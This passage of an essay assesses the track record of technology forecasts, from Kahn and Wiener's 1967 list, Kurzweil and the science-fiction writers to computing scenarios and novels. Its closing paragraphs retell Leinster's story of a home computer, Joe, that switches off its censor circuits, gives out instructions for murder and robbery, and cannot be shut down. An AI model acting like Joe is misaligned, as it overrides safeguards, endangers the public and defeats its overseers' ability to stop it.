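The list runs from lasers to artificial moons for lighting large areas at night. Kahn and Wiener began with twenty-five entries that almost anyone would call progress, such as better weather forecasts, and continued with twenty-five controversial ones, such as months-long human hibernation. They added the last fifty, which include most of the entries about computers, partly to show how easily someone could compile a list of a hundred. The wording is loose. Only two entries include a price (a television for under $20 and a copied page for under a cent), and none has its own date.

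Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list independently on a five-point scale. The grades were 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had come true, 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") for one that was just wrong, and 5 ("What?") for one that left the expert wondering what the authors had been thinking. Albright counted an entry as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred were.

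An entry could fail this test even when nearly the whole panel thought it had come true. If seven experts answer "Okay" and the eighth answers "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the entry fails. It would pass if one of the seven had answered "Bingo" instead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the experts differed greatly in how many entries they thought had happened. They agreed most on plainly worded entries, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

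Cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts and lasers got the best grades. Two entries on human hibernation, one on nuclear explosives for mining and one on cheap missile defence got the worst. Albright sorted the hundred entries into nine fields, including materials, health, defence, aerospace and the environment. About 80% of the entries on computers and communication passed, and no other field did better than 50%. By my count, fifteen to twenty entries concern computers or communication, so they account for 12 to 16 of the 45 successes. The pass rate for all other entries is a little under 40%.

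The economist John Kay had reached much the same view a few years earlier in *The future is not what it used to be*. He thought the list surprisingly good on electronics, including fax machines, real-time banking and pocket phones, but found very few successes outside it. He also wrote that Kahn and Wiener had expected people to use terminals connected to a central machine instead of owning computers. One entry does describe shared computers that homes would pay to use by the meter, but another lists home computers, and a third includes personal electronic equipment for computing. Whether Kahn and Wiener foresaw the personal computer therefore depends on which entry is graded.

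They were far too confident in the list as a whole. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. As evidence he cites their second list, of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so each of the main hundred should be above 83%. If they had given every entry 90% and 45 had happened, their Brier score would be 0.90, worse than the 0.5 from always answering 50%. Even if they meant only that most entries had a good chance, and the probability was 75% for each, the score would be 0.68.

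### Why computing was easier to predict

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends that anyone could see in 1967. The technologies behind computers and communication had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Falling costs also made innovation cheaper, so more people could learn and contribute, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for other fields with similar sustained trends.

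But other fields also had steady trends in the 1960s. In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler pointed to the speed of human travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 4,000 soon afterwards. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a set of well-known futurists in 2022, observes that Toffler tended to name trends just as they were about to stop. Kay notes that anyone who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and drugs in 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Albright's advice therefore works only for someone who can tell which trends will last. The 80% figure isn't evidence that Kahn and Wiener could do this, because they were about as optimistic about the fields where progress slowed.

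Later forecasts that extended the computing trend also failed. Luu describes futurists around 2000 who assumed that everything good about computers would keep doubling every eighteen months, even though undergraduate courses were already teaching that gains in speed faced serious obstacles. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

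### One futurist at 86% and at 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions about computers than almost anyone. According to his business associate Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 had come true and another 12 were off by only a year or two, for a combined 86%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and counted 4 correct out of the 59 he could judge, or 7%.

Stuart Armstrong's results fall in between. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he and a group of volunteers graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, and in 2020 he organised the same exercise for the predictions about 2019. According to Karnofsky's summary in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, true and false verdicts were about equal for 2009. For 2019, 52% of the verdicts were "false", the stronger of the two false grades, and the two grades together outnumbered true verdicts by almost three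 to one. Kurzweil did worse at twenty years than at ten, as one would expect of someone who mostly predicts things too early.

Luu objects that Armstrong's totals add up all the individual verdicts, although the volunteers skipped predictions at will. Averaging the verdicts on each prediction instead leaves only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 rated "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, so it also leaves only 32 (about 30%) rated flatly "false", which removes many of Kurzweil's worst failures.

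Futurists who grade their own predictions do well. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, has given verdicts such as "on track" and "needs a boost", for example in *How accurate are your forecasts* (Hines 2009). These verdicts describe a direction, so a prediction can earn a good grade before it has come true. He and his colleagues graded themselves about 67% accurate. When he later tried to grade Kahn and Wiener's hundred entries strictly, he found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000, near the panel's figure, and that another 25% were close. Counting the close ones would have raised the score to 74%, so leniency towards near misses could by itself explain the gap between 49% and 67%.

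Kurzweil's low score also seems to conflict with Albright's 80% for computing, since Kurzweil wrote mostly about computers too. The gap is partly explained by the kinds of predictions being scored. Kahn and Wiener's entry on "pervasive business use of computers" only required businesses to keep adopting machines they were already buying in 1967. Kurzweil set dates by which people would largely stop doing things the old way. He predicted that by 2009 they would create most text by speech recognition, and that by 2019 cables would have almost completely disappeared and computers would do most of the driving. Many of the devices existed by those dates, but they had not displaced keyboards, cables or drivers.

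The physicist Michio Kaku did even worse. Luu graded roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), in which Kaku said he was reporting a consensus among scientists, and found 3% of the predictions correct. Kaku predicted that the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. In 2022 he paid the consultancy Arb Research to test that claim using predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for entertaining readers, so he was less likely to be selecting people for lucky guesses.

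Arb collected about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, in 475 files, but none of their fiction. Its staff searched the files for predictions, and contractors helped to score them as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no trend at the time suggested. Arb offered $5 for every correction it accepted. Karnofsky looked only at predictions for thirty or more years ahead and dropped the ambiguous cases and near misses. Of the remaining predictions, 44% of Asimov's, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's were right.

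Karnofsky separately lists predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from his totals leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture.

| Author | What technology could do | Economic and cultural effects | Difficult predictions of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
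| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three predicted technologies better than their effects. Together they got 51% of their predictions about technology right and 35% of those about its effects, which supports Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge feasibility better than demand or social consequences. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the contractors rated difficulty decades later, so hindsight bias may have made the successes look easier.

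Asimov made some impressive predictions in 1964, including that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel, and he wrongly predicted the conquest of cancer, the common cold and tooth decay. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’ famous predictions*, disputes an earlier critic's verdict that Heinlein's predictions for 2000 were laughably inaccurate.

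Karnofsky concluded that the overall record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein was fine, and Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report*, says the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu thinks both verdicts are too generous. He found entries that Arb had marked as right although they weren't predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. He also counts near misses as wrong. Arb's figures don't separate near misses from ambiguous cases, but counting both as wrong gives a lower limit on accuracy of 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu concedes that the three would still score well above the futurists he graded himself.

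A small test of a different grader supports the same conclusion. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had language models extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The models gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, and generally scored the rest lower. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

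### Strict and lenient rules

Luu and Arb treat vague predictions differently. Luu refuses to score them, and he also excludes predictions that something "may" happen, because they can't be wrong. Arb scored more of these, and Karnofsky then left out the ones marked ambiguous. A reader of *Disappointment in the future*, a forum post about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, raised the same problem by asking whether a Luddite movement that went from 5,000 people to 10,000 would count as "growing".

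Arb and Luu both count an obvious prediction as a hit if it is specific enough. Arb also rates each prediction's difficulty, so readers can exclude the obvious ones. Luu argues that obvious hits shouldn't earn a forecaster credit for bold predictions that failed. He says Kurzweil had few successes and that most were dull, such as predicting that there would be no global economic collapse.

Luu counts a dated prediction as a miss if it came true late. Most predictions in Arb's collection had no date, so Arb assigned each one its author's average time horizon, which makes it hard to say whether an undated prediction came true on time.

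The next table applies each approach to three predictions. Luu graded the two by Kurzweil, and I reached the other verdicts by applying the rules.

| Prediction | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000: home computers that run the household and communicate with the outside world | Wrong, because they communicated but did not run the household | Near miss, so left out |
| Kurzweil, for 2019: computers making their own art and music in every field of the arts | Wrong in 2019 | Near miss, so left out |
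| Kurzweil, for 2019: wide use of cochlear implants | Right | Right, but easy |

The strict grader reports one success in three (33%) and the lenient grader one in one (100%), though both applied their rules correctly. The choice of rules also changed the score for nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years. Luu gives them 50% as written, and between 7 and 8 out of 9 if being right about the direction is enough. Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so the score is weak evidence about programmers in general.

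The better grading rule depends on the decision. If the postal company wants to know when to build its depots, a prediction that comes true eight years late has cost it money, and strict grading is right. If it only wants to know which technologies to watch, the lenient grade is more informative. For example, programs that produce pictures and music on request spread within about four years of the date Kurzweil gave for computer artists. Karnofsky similarly says that Kurzweil will look prescient but early if AI does transform the century.

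Whichever scoring rules we use, it is unclear whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled experts in 1967 on how likely each of the hundred innovations was. A score of 45% would be impressive if informed people had given the average entry a 10% chance, but poor if they had given it 80%. Karnofsky also admits that he has no benchmark and relies on his own sense of how hard the predictions were. He accepts that past futurists were overconfident but rejects the claim that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Critics tend to treat these as one claim. I think the scored lists support him on technology, less so on dates, and least on social effects.

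### The list and the world around it

Kahn and Wiener's social predictions were that rich countries would become "postindustrial" and business firms would no longer be the main source of innovation. They also expected work and achievement to matter less to people. Borden (2020), in *So how did these predictions for 2020 work out*, recalls that they expected Americans to work 26 hours a week by 2020. Computers had spread through American offices much as the list implied, but the average work week in 2018 was still nearly 35 hours.

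These expectations were part of a larger set of projections that Albright's panel did not grade. Kahn and Wiener combined their most likely trends into a "surprise-free" projection they called the Standard World, which left out wars, revolutions and depressions. They sketched eight variations on it, and in all of them they assumed few and minor changes to the frontiers of established nations. For 2000 they placed the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991, among the early postindustrial countries, with 350 million people. But they also warned that 33 years without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising, so they can't have expected the Standard World to come true as written.

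The score for the hundred innovations is therefore little evidence of how accurate these scenarios were. The authors compiled the list with suggestions from four other people, to give a quick impression of science and technology, and did not derive it from the Standard World. The entries are also independent of one another, so a panel can mark pocket phones right and undersea colonies wrong without either verdict affecting the other. In a scenario, later events follow from earlier ones, so a single wrong step, such as a Soviet Union that survives, can make much of what comes after it wrong even if every innovation arrives on time.

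## Published scenarios of computing and the internet compared with what happened

A published scenario connects a device with its user, the company that supplies it and the society around them, unlike an entry in Kahn and Wiener's list. Its author can therefore be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. Each scenario below either had a date that has now passed or has had thirty years to come true. They test Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge feasibility better than timing, demand or consequences. They also show how well their authors guessed which companies would deliver a technology, a subject that lists of inventions seldom cover.

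### Four visions of everyday computing

Between 1987 and 2001, four organisations that were selling products or seeking funding published stories about people using future computers. Apple's short film *Knowledge Navigator* (1987) shows a professor talking to an assistant, who appears as a man in a bow tie on the screen of a tablet that folds like a book. The assistant reads out the professor's messages and takes his calls. To prepare a lecture on deforestation in the Amazon, the professor asks for "all the new articles I haven't read yet" and brings in a colleague by video. He also asks for a paper from about five years earlier, and the assistant finds one from 2006, so the film is set in about 2011.

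Apple's 1987 film Knowledge Navigator, apparently set in 2011, showed a professor discussing the literature on deforestation with a talking assistant on a tablet. Apple launched the iPad in 2010 and put Siri, a talking assistant, on its phones in October 2011. Few scenarios have been so accurate on timing, and fewer still have come true through the company that made them. But Siri could only do simple tasks such as setting an alarm or sending a message, and couldn't discuss the literature on deforestation. Most people could have that conversation only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than ten years later than the film had suggested.

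Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre PARC, argued in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that laptops and "knowledge navigators" like Apple's were a transitional step, because a single box that demands attention can't fade into the background. He wanted "hundreds of computers per room", from inch-wide tabs to wall-sized boards, which people would use without noticing. His scenario follows a woman called Sal through a morning. Her alarm clock senses that she is waking and asks "coffee?" She finds a lost manual because the manufacturer hid a beeping tab in its cover. Her car's mirror alerts her to a traffic jam, and at work she edits a document on the wall with a colleague in another office.

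Weiser expected this to become the dominant way of using computers within twenty years, by about 2011. Nearly everything Sal does is now possible, but people mostly do it with the sort of machine Weiser had dismissed, a personal one that its owner carries everywhere and looks at all day. He was also wrong that most people would still prefer their news on paper and that "computer addicts" would become rarer.

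He was more accurate about the technical obstacles. He expected the processors and displays to be ready by 2000 and software and networks to cause more trouble, partly because a mobile device would need three different kinds of connection. Phones still have separate radios for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the mobile network.

In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and his colleague John Seely Brown later predicted that ubiquitous computing would overtake the personal computer around 2005 to 2020. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the computer scientist Paul Dourish think it did arrive. In a passage quoted in Experientia's *Ubiquitous computing is messy*, they argue that researchers failed to notice because they expected something seamless and orderly, and the real thing was messy. By that standard Weiser's timing was roughly right, but the standard is lenient because it sets aside seamlessness,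 which was his main idea, and credits him with foreseeing the spread of cheap chips, which followed from trends he could already see.

In 1993 the telephone company AT&T ran a series of advertisements that asked "Have you ever...?" about some marvel and answered "You will." Twenty-five years later, the radio station KQED found that almost every promise had come true, though often through other companies. The advertisements showed people using the familiar devices of 1993 to do new things, such as buying concert tickets from cash machines, making video calls from pay phones and sending faxes from the beach. *With Innovation, You Will* counts 14 technologies in the series and dates the arrival of the last to 2025. AT&T had set no dates, so even a 32-year wait counts as a success. According to sponsored content about the campaign in Wired (2018), the predictions came from work already under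 way at Bell Labs, the company's research arm. If so, their accuracy is less surprising, because the advertisements were partly describing prototypes.

The last of the four visions came from a European Commission advisory group that wanted to guide the Commission's research funding, and thirty-five experts helped to develop it. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) tells four stories in which computers in walls, clothes and cars recognise people and respond to them. Maria arrives in an Asian country on a sales trip, wearing a single device on her wrist that gets her through immigration and unlocks her hired car. Dimitrios has a "Digital Me" that answers his calls in his own voice and tries to stall his wife. Carmen asks aloud for a lift to work, and the system finds her a non-smoking driver. Annette and Solomon go to a study centre that talks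 to them about their assignments and plans their day.

Almost nobody lived like Maria or Carmen in 2010. Ducatel and colleagues expected Maria's trip to be the easiest to achieve, but according to Quartz, the first mainstream smartwatches appeared only in 2013 and 2014. They expected Carmen's shared ride to take longer because they thought it needed large networks of sensors and a change in public habits. Yet the French company now called BlaBlaCar was already matching drivers with passengers through a website in 2006.

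| Function | How the story supplied it | How people got it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a document from the beach | Fax (AT&T) | E-mail on phones, from BlackBerry and then Apple, in the 2000s |
| Buying concert tickets from a machine | Cash machine (AT&T) | Ticketmaster's website, from 1996 |
| Choosing a film at any hour | Service from AT&T | Netflix streaming, from 2007 |
| Asking a bedside device for something | Alarm clock that knows two words (Weiser) | Amazon Echo, from 2014 |
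| Finding a lost object | Tab fitted by the manufacturer (Weiser) | Tags that owners buy, from Tile in about 2013 and Apple in 2021 |
| Taking calls on the wrist | Device that replaces the phone and laptop (Ducatel and colleagues) | Apple Watch, from 2015, as an addition to both |

The forecasts were least accurate about which companies would succeed. Ducatel and colleagues suggested that an existing phone maker might build Maria's device, and noted that Europe led that industry. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, phones running Google's Android followed in 2008, and Nokia, the Finnish market leader, sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. Quartz recalls that in 1995 Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, described a "wallet PC" that was in most respects a smartphone, but Microsoft's own phones failed. He also expected cable and telephone companies to lead in video on demand, but Netflix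 did.

One guess about industry was more accurate. In their commentary on Maria's story, Ducatel and colleagues imagined a boom in start-ups making software agents, beginning in 2004, which the United States would capture because of its technical lead and access to risk capital. American companies did lead such a boom, but it came about twenty years later.

### Advertising, misuse and concentrated power

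The optimists discussed misuse, but outside their stories. After describing Sal's morning, Weiser warned that a network of such computers could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and he named marketing firms among the possible abusers. He was confident, though, that encryption could give people better privacy than they had in 1991 if designers built it in from the start. In the story, Sal's windows show her the trails of passing neighbours and "privacy conventions" help to keep out video, whereas many households now have doorbells that film the street.

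Ducatel and colleagues likewise warned of identity theft and of people locked out of their own services. They saw that Maria might become dependent on one supplier, because it would own the software agents that knew her habits. This fairly describes the hold that phone platforms later had over their users, but Maria never suffers from it in the scenario. Their summary lists five possible business models, including "free" services paid for by advertising, but the longer discussion lists only four and omits advertising.

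Targeted advertising appears once in the stories, when Carmen's device tells her on her walk to work that a Chardonnay she likes is on promotion, and she adds it to her shopping. The story presents this as a convenience and doesn't explain who paid for the message or what the seller knew about her. By 2010, Google was earning more than 90% of its revenue of about $29 billion from advertising.

Jeff Johnson, a software designer who had chaired Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, described a worst case for about ten years ahead in his story *The Information Hypeway* (1996). Companies would record and analyse most of what people did online and use it to target advertisements, set insurance rates and judge job applicants. Some services would offer a token product and make their money by selling lists of their customers. A few companies would control both the network and most of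 what ran on it. On these subjects, Johnson's scenario was far closer to what happened than those of Apple, Weiser, AT&T or the European group.

But he was wrong about the machines and the firms. He extrapolated from a Time Warner trial in Florida, in which families could order pizzas and films through a box on the television but couldn't send e-mail. He thought that most Americans would use boxes like these instead of the internet, and that the carriers would keep small businesses and individuals from publishing. He also believed that letting people search a network for what they wanted would leave little need for advertising or for collecting data about them. People did get such a network, and Google built its advertising business on it.

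Johnson found the misuse because he was looking for it, and he said he was leaving out the benefits. A later European project did something similar for ambient intelligence. *Dark scenarios* (2010) describes how the researchers wrote four stories of things going wrong, checked that the technology was probable, and looked for press reports of similar events. This is an easy way to get misuse into a scenario, though it will mostly turn up the kinds that journalists have already reported.

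### The Long Boom and its ten spoilers

In July 1997, the cover of *Wired* magazine promised 25 years of peace, wealth and a cleaner planet (Dunn, *The end of the Long Boom*, 2022). Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, and Peter Schwartz wrote the cover story, "The Long Boom". Schwartz's consultancy had done much to spread Shell's practice of writing several contrasting scenarios, but this time he mostly wrote one. A critic in The Good Men Project objected that futurists aren't supposed to commit to a single future, and that doing so had turned the scenario into a forecast.

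Wibbels, in *Wired Magazine 1997*, quotes the essay's claim that sustained growth could eventually "double the world's economy every dozen years". That requires growth of about 6% a year and would have made the world economy more than four times as large by 2022. Output in fact roughly doubled, growing by about 3% a year, or 3.5% adjusted for price differences between countries, which is about half the pace in the essay. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the book that followed based its vision on growth of 4% to 6%, and the world fell short of that range too.

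*The Long Boom* predicted the spread of the internet better than its consequences. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, focuses more on the sidebar, where Schwartz and Leyden listed ten things that could cut the boom short. The list recirculates online every year or so, and Snopes has confirmed that it is genuine. Karpf writes that basically all ten came true. The table grades them more strictly, for the 25 years to 2022.

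| What could go wrong | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A new Cold War between China and the US, close to a hot one | Tariffs from 2018, then limits on chip exports | Right |
| New technologies bring no productivity gains | American productivity grew fast until the mid-2000s, then slowly | Half right |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | It invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 | Right |
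| European integration stops | Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, and Britain left in 2020 | Wrong |
| Climate change disrupts food, with famines | Prices jumped several times, mostly for other reasons | Half right |
| Crime and terrorism make the world withdraw in fear | Wars and tighter borders followed the attacks of 2001, but trade kept growing | Half right |
| Pollution causes a surge in cancer that overwhelms health systems | No such surge | Wrong |
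| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail | Oil passed $140 a barrel in 2008, but solar and wind power became cheap | Half right |
| A plague kills 200 million people | Covid-19 killed roughly 15 million in its first two years | Half right |
| A cultural backlash stops progress | Too vague to grade | None |

The list scores seven out of nine if half-right entries count as successes, and two out of nine if they don't. Schwartz and Leyden said only that these things could happen, and gave no dates or odds. The list doesn't mention a financial crisis, although the crash of 2008 caused one of the two global recessions of the period, and none of its ten entries concerns what internet companies might do with their users' data.

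Karpf's other criticism is that the essay depends on several assumptions at once, including that few people would use new technology to do harm. As in the ambient intelligence stories, the writers listed the dangers, here in a sidebar, but none of them changed the plot.

### What experts thought of stories about 2020

Unlike *The Long Boom*, the Pew Internet & American Life Project's *Future of the Internet II* (2006) reports how many informed people believed its scenarios. Between November 2005 and April 2006, Pew and Elon University asked internet experts to agree or disagree with seven short scenarios for 2020. They wrote the scenarios to provoke discussion and did not present them as likely.

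According to InternetNews' *Internet Visionaries*, 56% of the 742 experts agreed that a low-cost global network would be thriving and available to most people by 2020. About 60% of the world's population was online by then, so the forecast was right on timing and fairly close on adoption, though cost still kept many people offline. The majority also expected virtual reality to be compelling by 2020. Headsets existed by then, but few people used them regularly. The majority expected people to stay in control of their technology, which was correct as of 2020, while 42% were pessimistic, according to beSpacific's *Pew Internet Project Releases Second Report on Future of the Internet*.

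The widest split in the survey was over a prediction that opponents of technology would commit acts of terror against the internet, with 58% agreeing and 35% disagreeing (Bradner, 2006). In the spring of 2020, arsonists in Britain attacked dozens of mobile phone masts, some of them believing that 5G signals spread Covid-19. A lenient grader would accept these attacks as fulfilling the prediction, while a strict one would want an organised movement. Opinion was divided evenly enough that neither grade would count much against the group, but the split shows readers that the experts were unsure, which a single confident story would not.

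The experts split 46% to 49% on whether the benefits of greater transparency would outweigh the loss of privacy, a question no grader could settle because the answer depends on how much a person values each. Janna Quitney Anderson, the report's lead author, said in the summary posted by Lovink (2006) that the people building the internet often agreed about where the technology was going, but much less about its social and political effects.

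A follow-up survey, *Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008), did well on both the technology and its social consequences. Respondents expected a mobile device to be the main way most people in the world got online by 2020, and it was. They also correctly expected people and organisations to become more transparent without necessarily becoming more honest or tolerant. That second forecast was pessimistic, and it may be easier to predict that a technology won't improve people's behaviour than to predict what it will do instead.

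### Why a wide set of scenarios always seems to contain the future

The four ambient intelligence stories all broadly resemble the world of the 2010s, but none matches it in detail. Ducatel and colleagues arranged them along two axes, one from efficiency to sociability and the other from the individual to the community. Smartphones serve all of these purposes, which explains the broad resemblance.

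A set of scenarios looks better than it is when it includes opposite outcomes that together cover every possibility, as the postal company's matrix does. Vague axes make this worse, because a grader can place almost any outcome at either end.

Writing more stories also raises the chance that one does well by luck. Suppose each story has ten details, and each detail independently has a 30% chance of coming true. A single story then has about a 15% chance of getting at least half its details right. The chance that at least one story does so is about 48% with four stories and about 80% with ten. Readers remember the story that did well, and its author can truthfully say that the set contained the outcome.

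Leaving out probabilities hides how adding scenarios worsens a forecast. If planners had to state odds and gave each of *n* scenarios an equal share, their Brier score (lower is better) would be 1 − 1/*n* whichever one happened, or 0.75 for four scenarios and 0.9 for ten. Someone with no idea which scenario was likelier would get the same score, so including the outcome among the scenarios does not show foresight.

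*The Long Boom* and its sidebar of ten spoilers are an extreme case of scenarios that cover a wide range of outcomes. Each spoiler can happen or not, which allows 1,024 combinations, and readers who expect prosperity and readers who expect trouble can both find support in the essay. The set still left out the financial crisis, and readers who check only whether the boom ended early would not notice this omission.

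A set of scenarios can still fail on an assumption that all its stories share, because none of them explores what happens if that assumption is wrong. In all four ambient intelligence stories, computing is built into rooms, clothes and wristbands, and the software serves its user. By 2010, people were instead buying smartphones that they had to hold and look at, and the most popular services on them worked partly for advertisers. The postal company can check its own matrix for shared assumptions before it spends any money. All four of its worlds assume that people in the countryside will keep ordering parcels, and that the company, rather than the online retailer with its own drones, will deliver them.

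## Fiction and fiction-based exercises

Unlike the companies and officials who published scenarios of computing, novelists seldom have something to sell or a policy to shape. Few mean to forecast, yet people often cite a handful of old stories as the best predictions anyone made. A story can match later events, raise a question nobody had asked, or prompt a reader to build what it describes. Admirers tend to credit a famous story with all three, so the evidence for each needs checking separately.

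### A video call in 1909

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) imagines people living alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. A woman called Vashti holds a round plate that takes fifteen seconds to glow and then shows her son, who lives on the other side of the earth. She knows several thousand people but has met few of them. She gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music from her armchair, and her audience listens from theirs. When she lets callers through again after three minutes of isolation, all the questions and invitations she missed arrive at once. The picture on the plate loses the finer shades of expression, but people have decided it is good enough.

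E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" combines video calls with airships, pneumatic post and a printed manual, in which Vashti looks up her flight on page 1367. Forster didn't think of having the machine that carries the calls also look up the timetable. In the story, people have almost given up travel because every place has become alike, whereas airlines now carry several billion passengers a year.

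The video call was an old idea by then. In December 1878 the magazine *Punch* had printed George du Maurier's cartoon of parents in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon over a wide screen. Forster's more original guesses were about behaviour, such as Vashti's impatience and her thousands of shallow friendships. Most of the futurists in the scored lists did worst on questions about behaviour.

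There is no sign that the story influenced anyone who built such systems. It gained its reputation for foresight only after the technology existed. For much of the twentieth century, critics mostly ignored it or treated it as a youthful folly, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*.

### Wells, Szilard and the atomic bomb

In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) wrote about "atomic bombs" three decades before anyone made one. In the novel, a chemist called Holsten sets off atomic disintegration in a speck of bismuth in 1933. Atomic engines enter power stations in 1953, and in 1956 a world war destroys the major cities. In reality, Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie discovered artificial radioactivity in January 1934, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and the Soviet Union connected a nuclear power station to its grid in 1954.

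Wells chose the dates partly to suit the plot, though they look uncanny. In a 1921 preface, he explained that he had delayed the war until 1956 to give the chemist time to get on with his discovery. The book also has French factories producing thirty thousand atomic aeroplanes in 1943, ten years before the first atomic engine, but that date is presumably a mistake.

The physics in Wells's *The World Set Free* was mostly wrong. The bombs work by speeding up radioactive decay, with no chain reaction. An airman bites through a celluloid stud to let in air and throws the bomb over the side by hand. It then burrows into the ground and goes on exploding for weeks or years, losing half its power every seventeen days. Atomic cars replace the old kind within three years, and the engines produce gold as a waste product. After the war, the surviving leaders set up a world government. Wells was right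 that the battlefields would stay radioactive, and roughly right that one person could carry enough energy to wreck half a city. He wrote in 1921 that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits".

Wells took the central idea of *The World Set Free* from the chemist Frederick Soddy. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that long passages came from that book's eleventh chapter.

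In his recollections, *England 1933*, the physicist Leo Szilard did not credit this novel with giving him the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, though other people often do. He says he read it in Berlin in 1932 and was greatly impressed, but took it as fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. He began to wonder in London in September 1933, after newspapers reported that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called the industrial use of atomic energy "moonshine". While waiting to cross a street, Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

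The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article traces Leo Szilard's earlier interest in atomic energy to conversations with Otto Mandl, who thought that mankind needed to leave the earth to escape its wars. Mandl had also bought the German rights to H. G. Wells's books, so Wells may have influenced Szilard indirectly.

The novel's clearest effect came in the spring of 1934, a few months after the street crossing, when Szilard applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He recalled that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

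Szilard told this story decades later, and in one version he misdated the novel to 1933. Details of the street-crossing story are also disputed, according to the blog Nuclear Secrecy. Even if his memory was accurate, the secrecy achieved little. After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in late 1938, several groups saw that a chain reaction might be possible, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurements in the spring of 1939 although Szilard had asked for silence. The novel led one physicist to worry about the consequences of a chain reaction before he had found an element that could sustain one, but it probably didn't speed up the bomb's development.

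A story can also inspire an inventor without predicting anything. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, traced his interest in spaceflight to Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Martians invade England.

### The computer in the living room

In Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), every home has a "logic", a machine with a keyboard and a screen. People use logics to make video calls, watch old programmes, check share prices and get the children's homework done. Each logic connects to "the tank", a building full of recorded facts that is linked to similar buildings all over the country.

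A tiny manufacturing fault gives one logic, Joe, the ambition to be more useful. Joe disables the "censor circuits" that block dangerous questions and invites everyone to ask for whatever they want. People learn how to poison a spouse undetected, forge money and rob banks. Anyone who types in a neighbour's name can read about her marriages and her real age. The engineers can't shut the tank down, because it has done the computing for every business for years.

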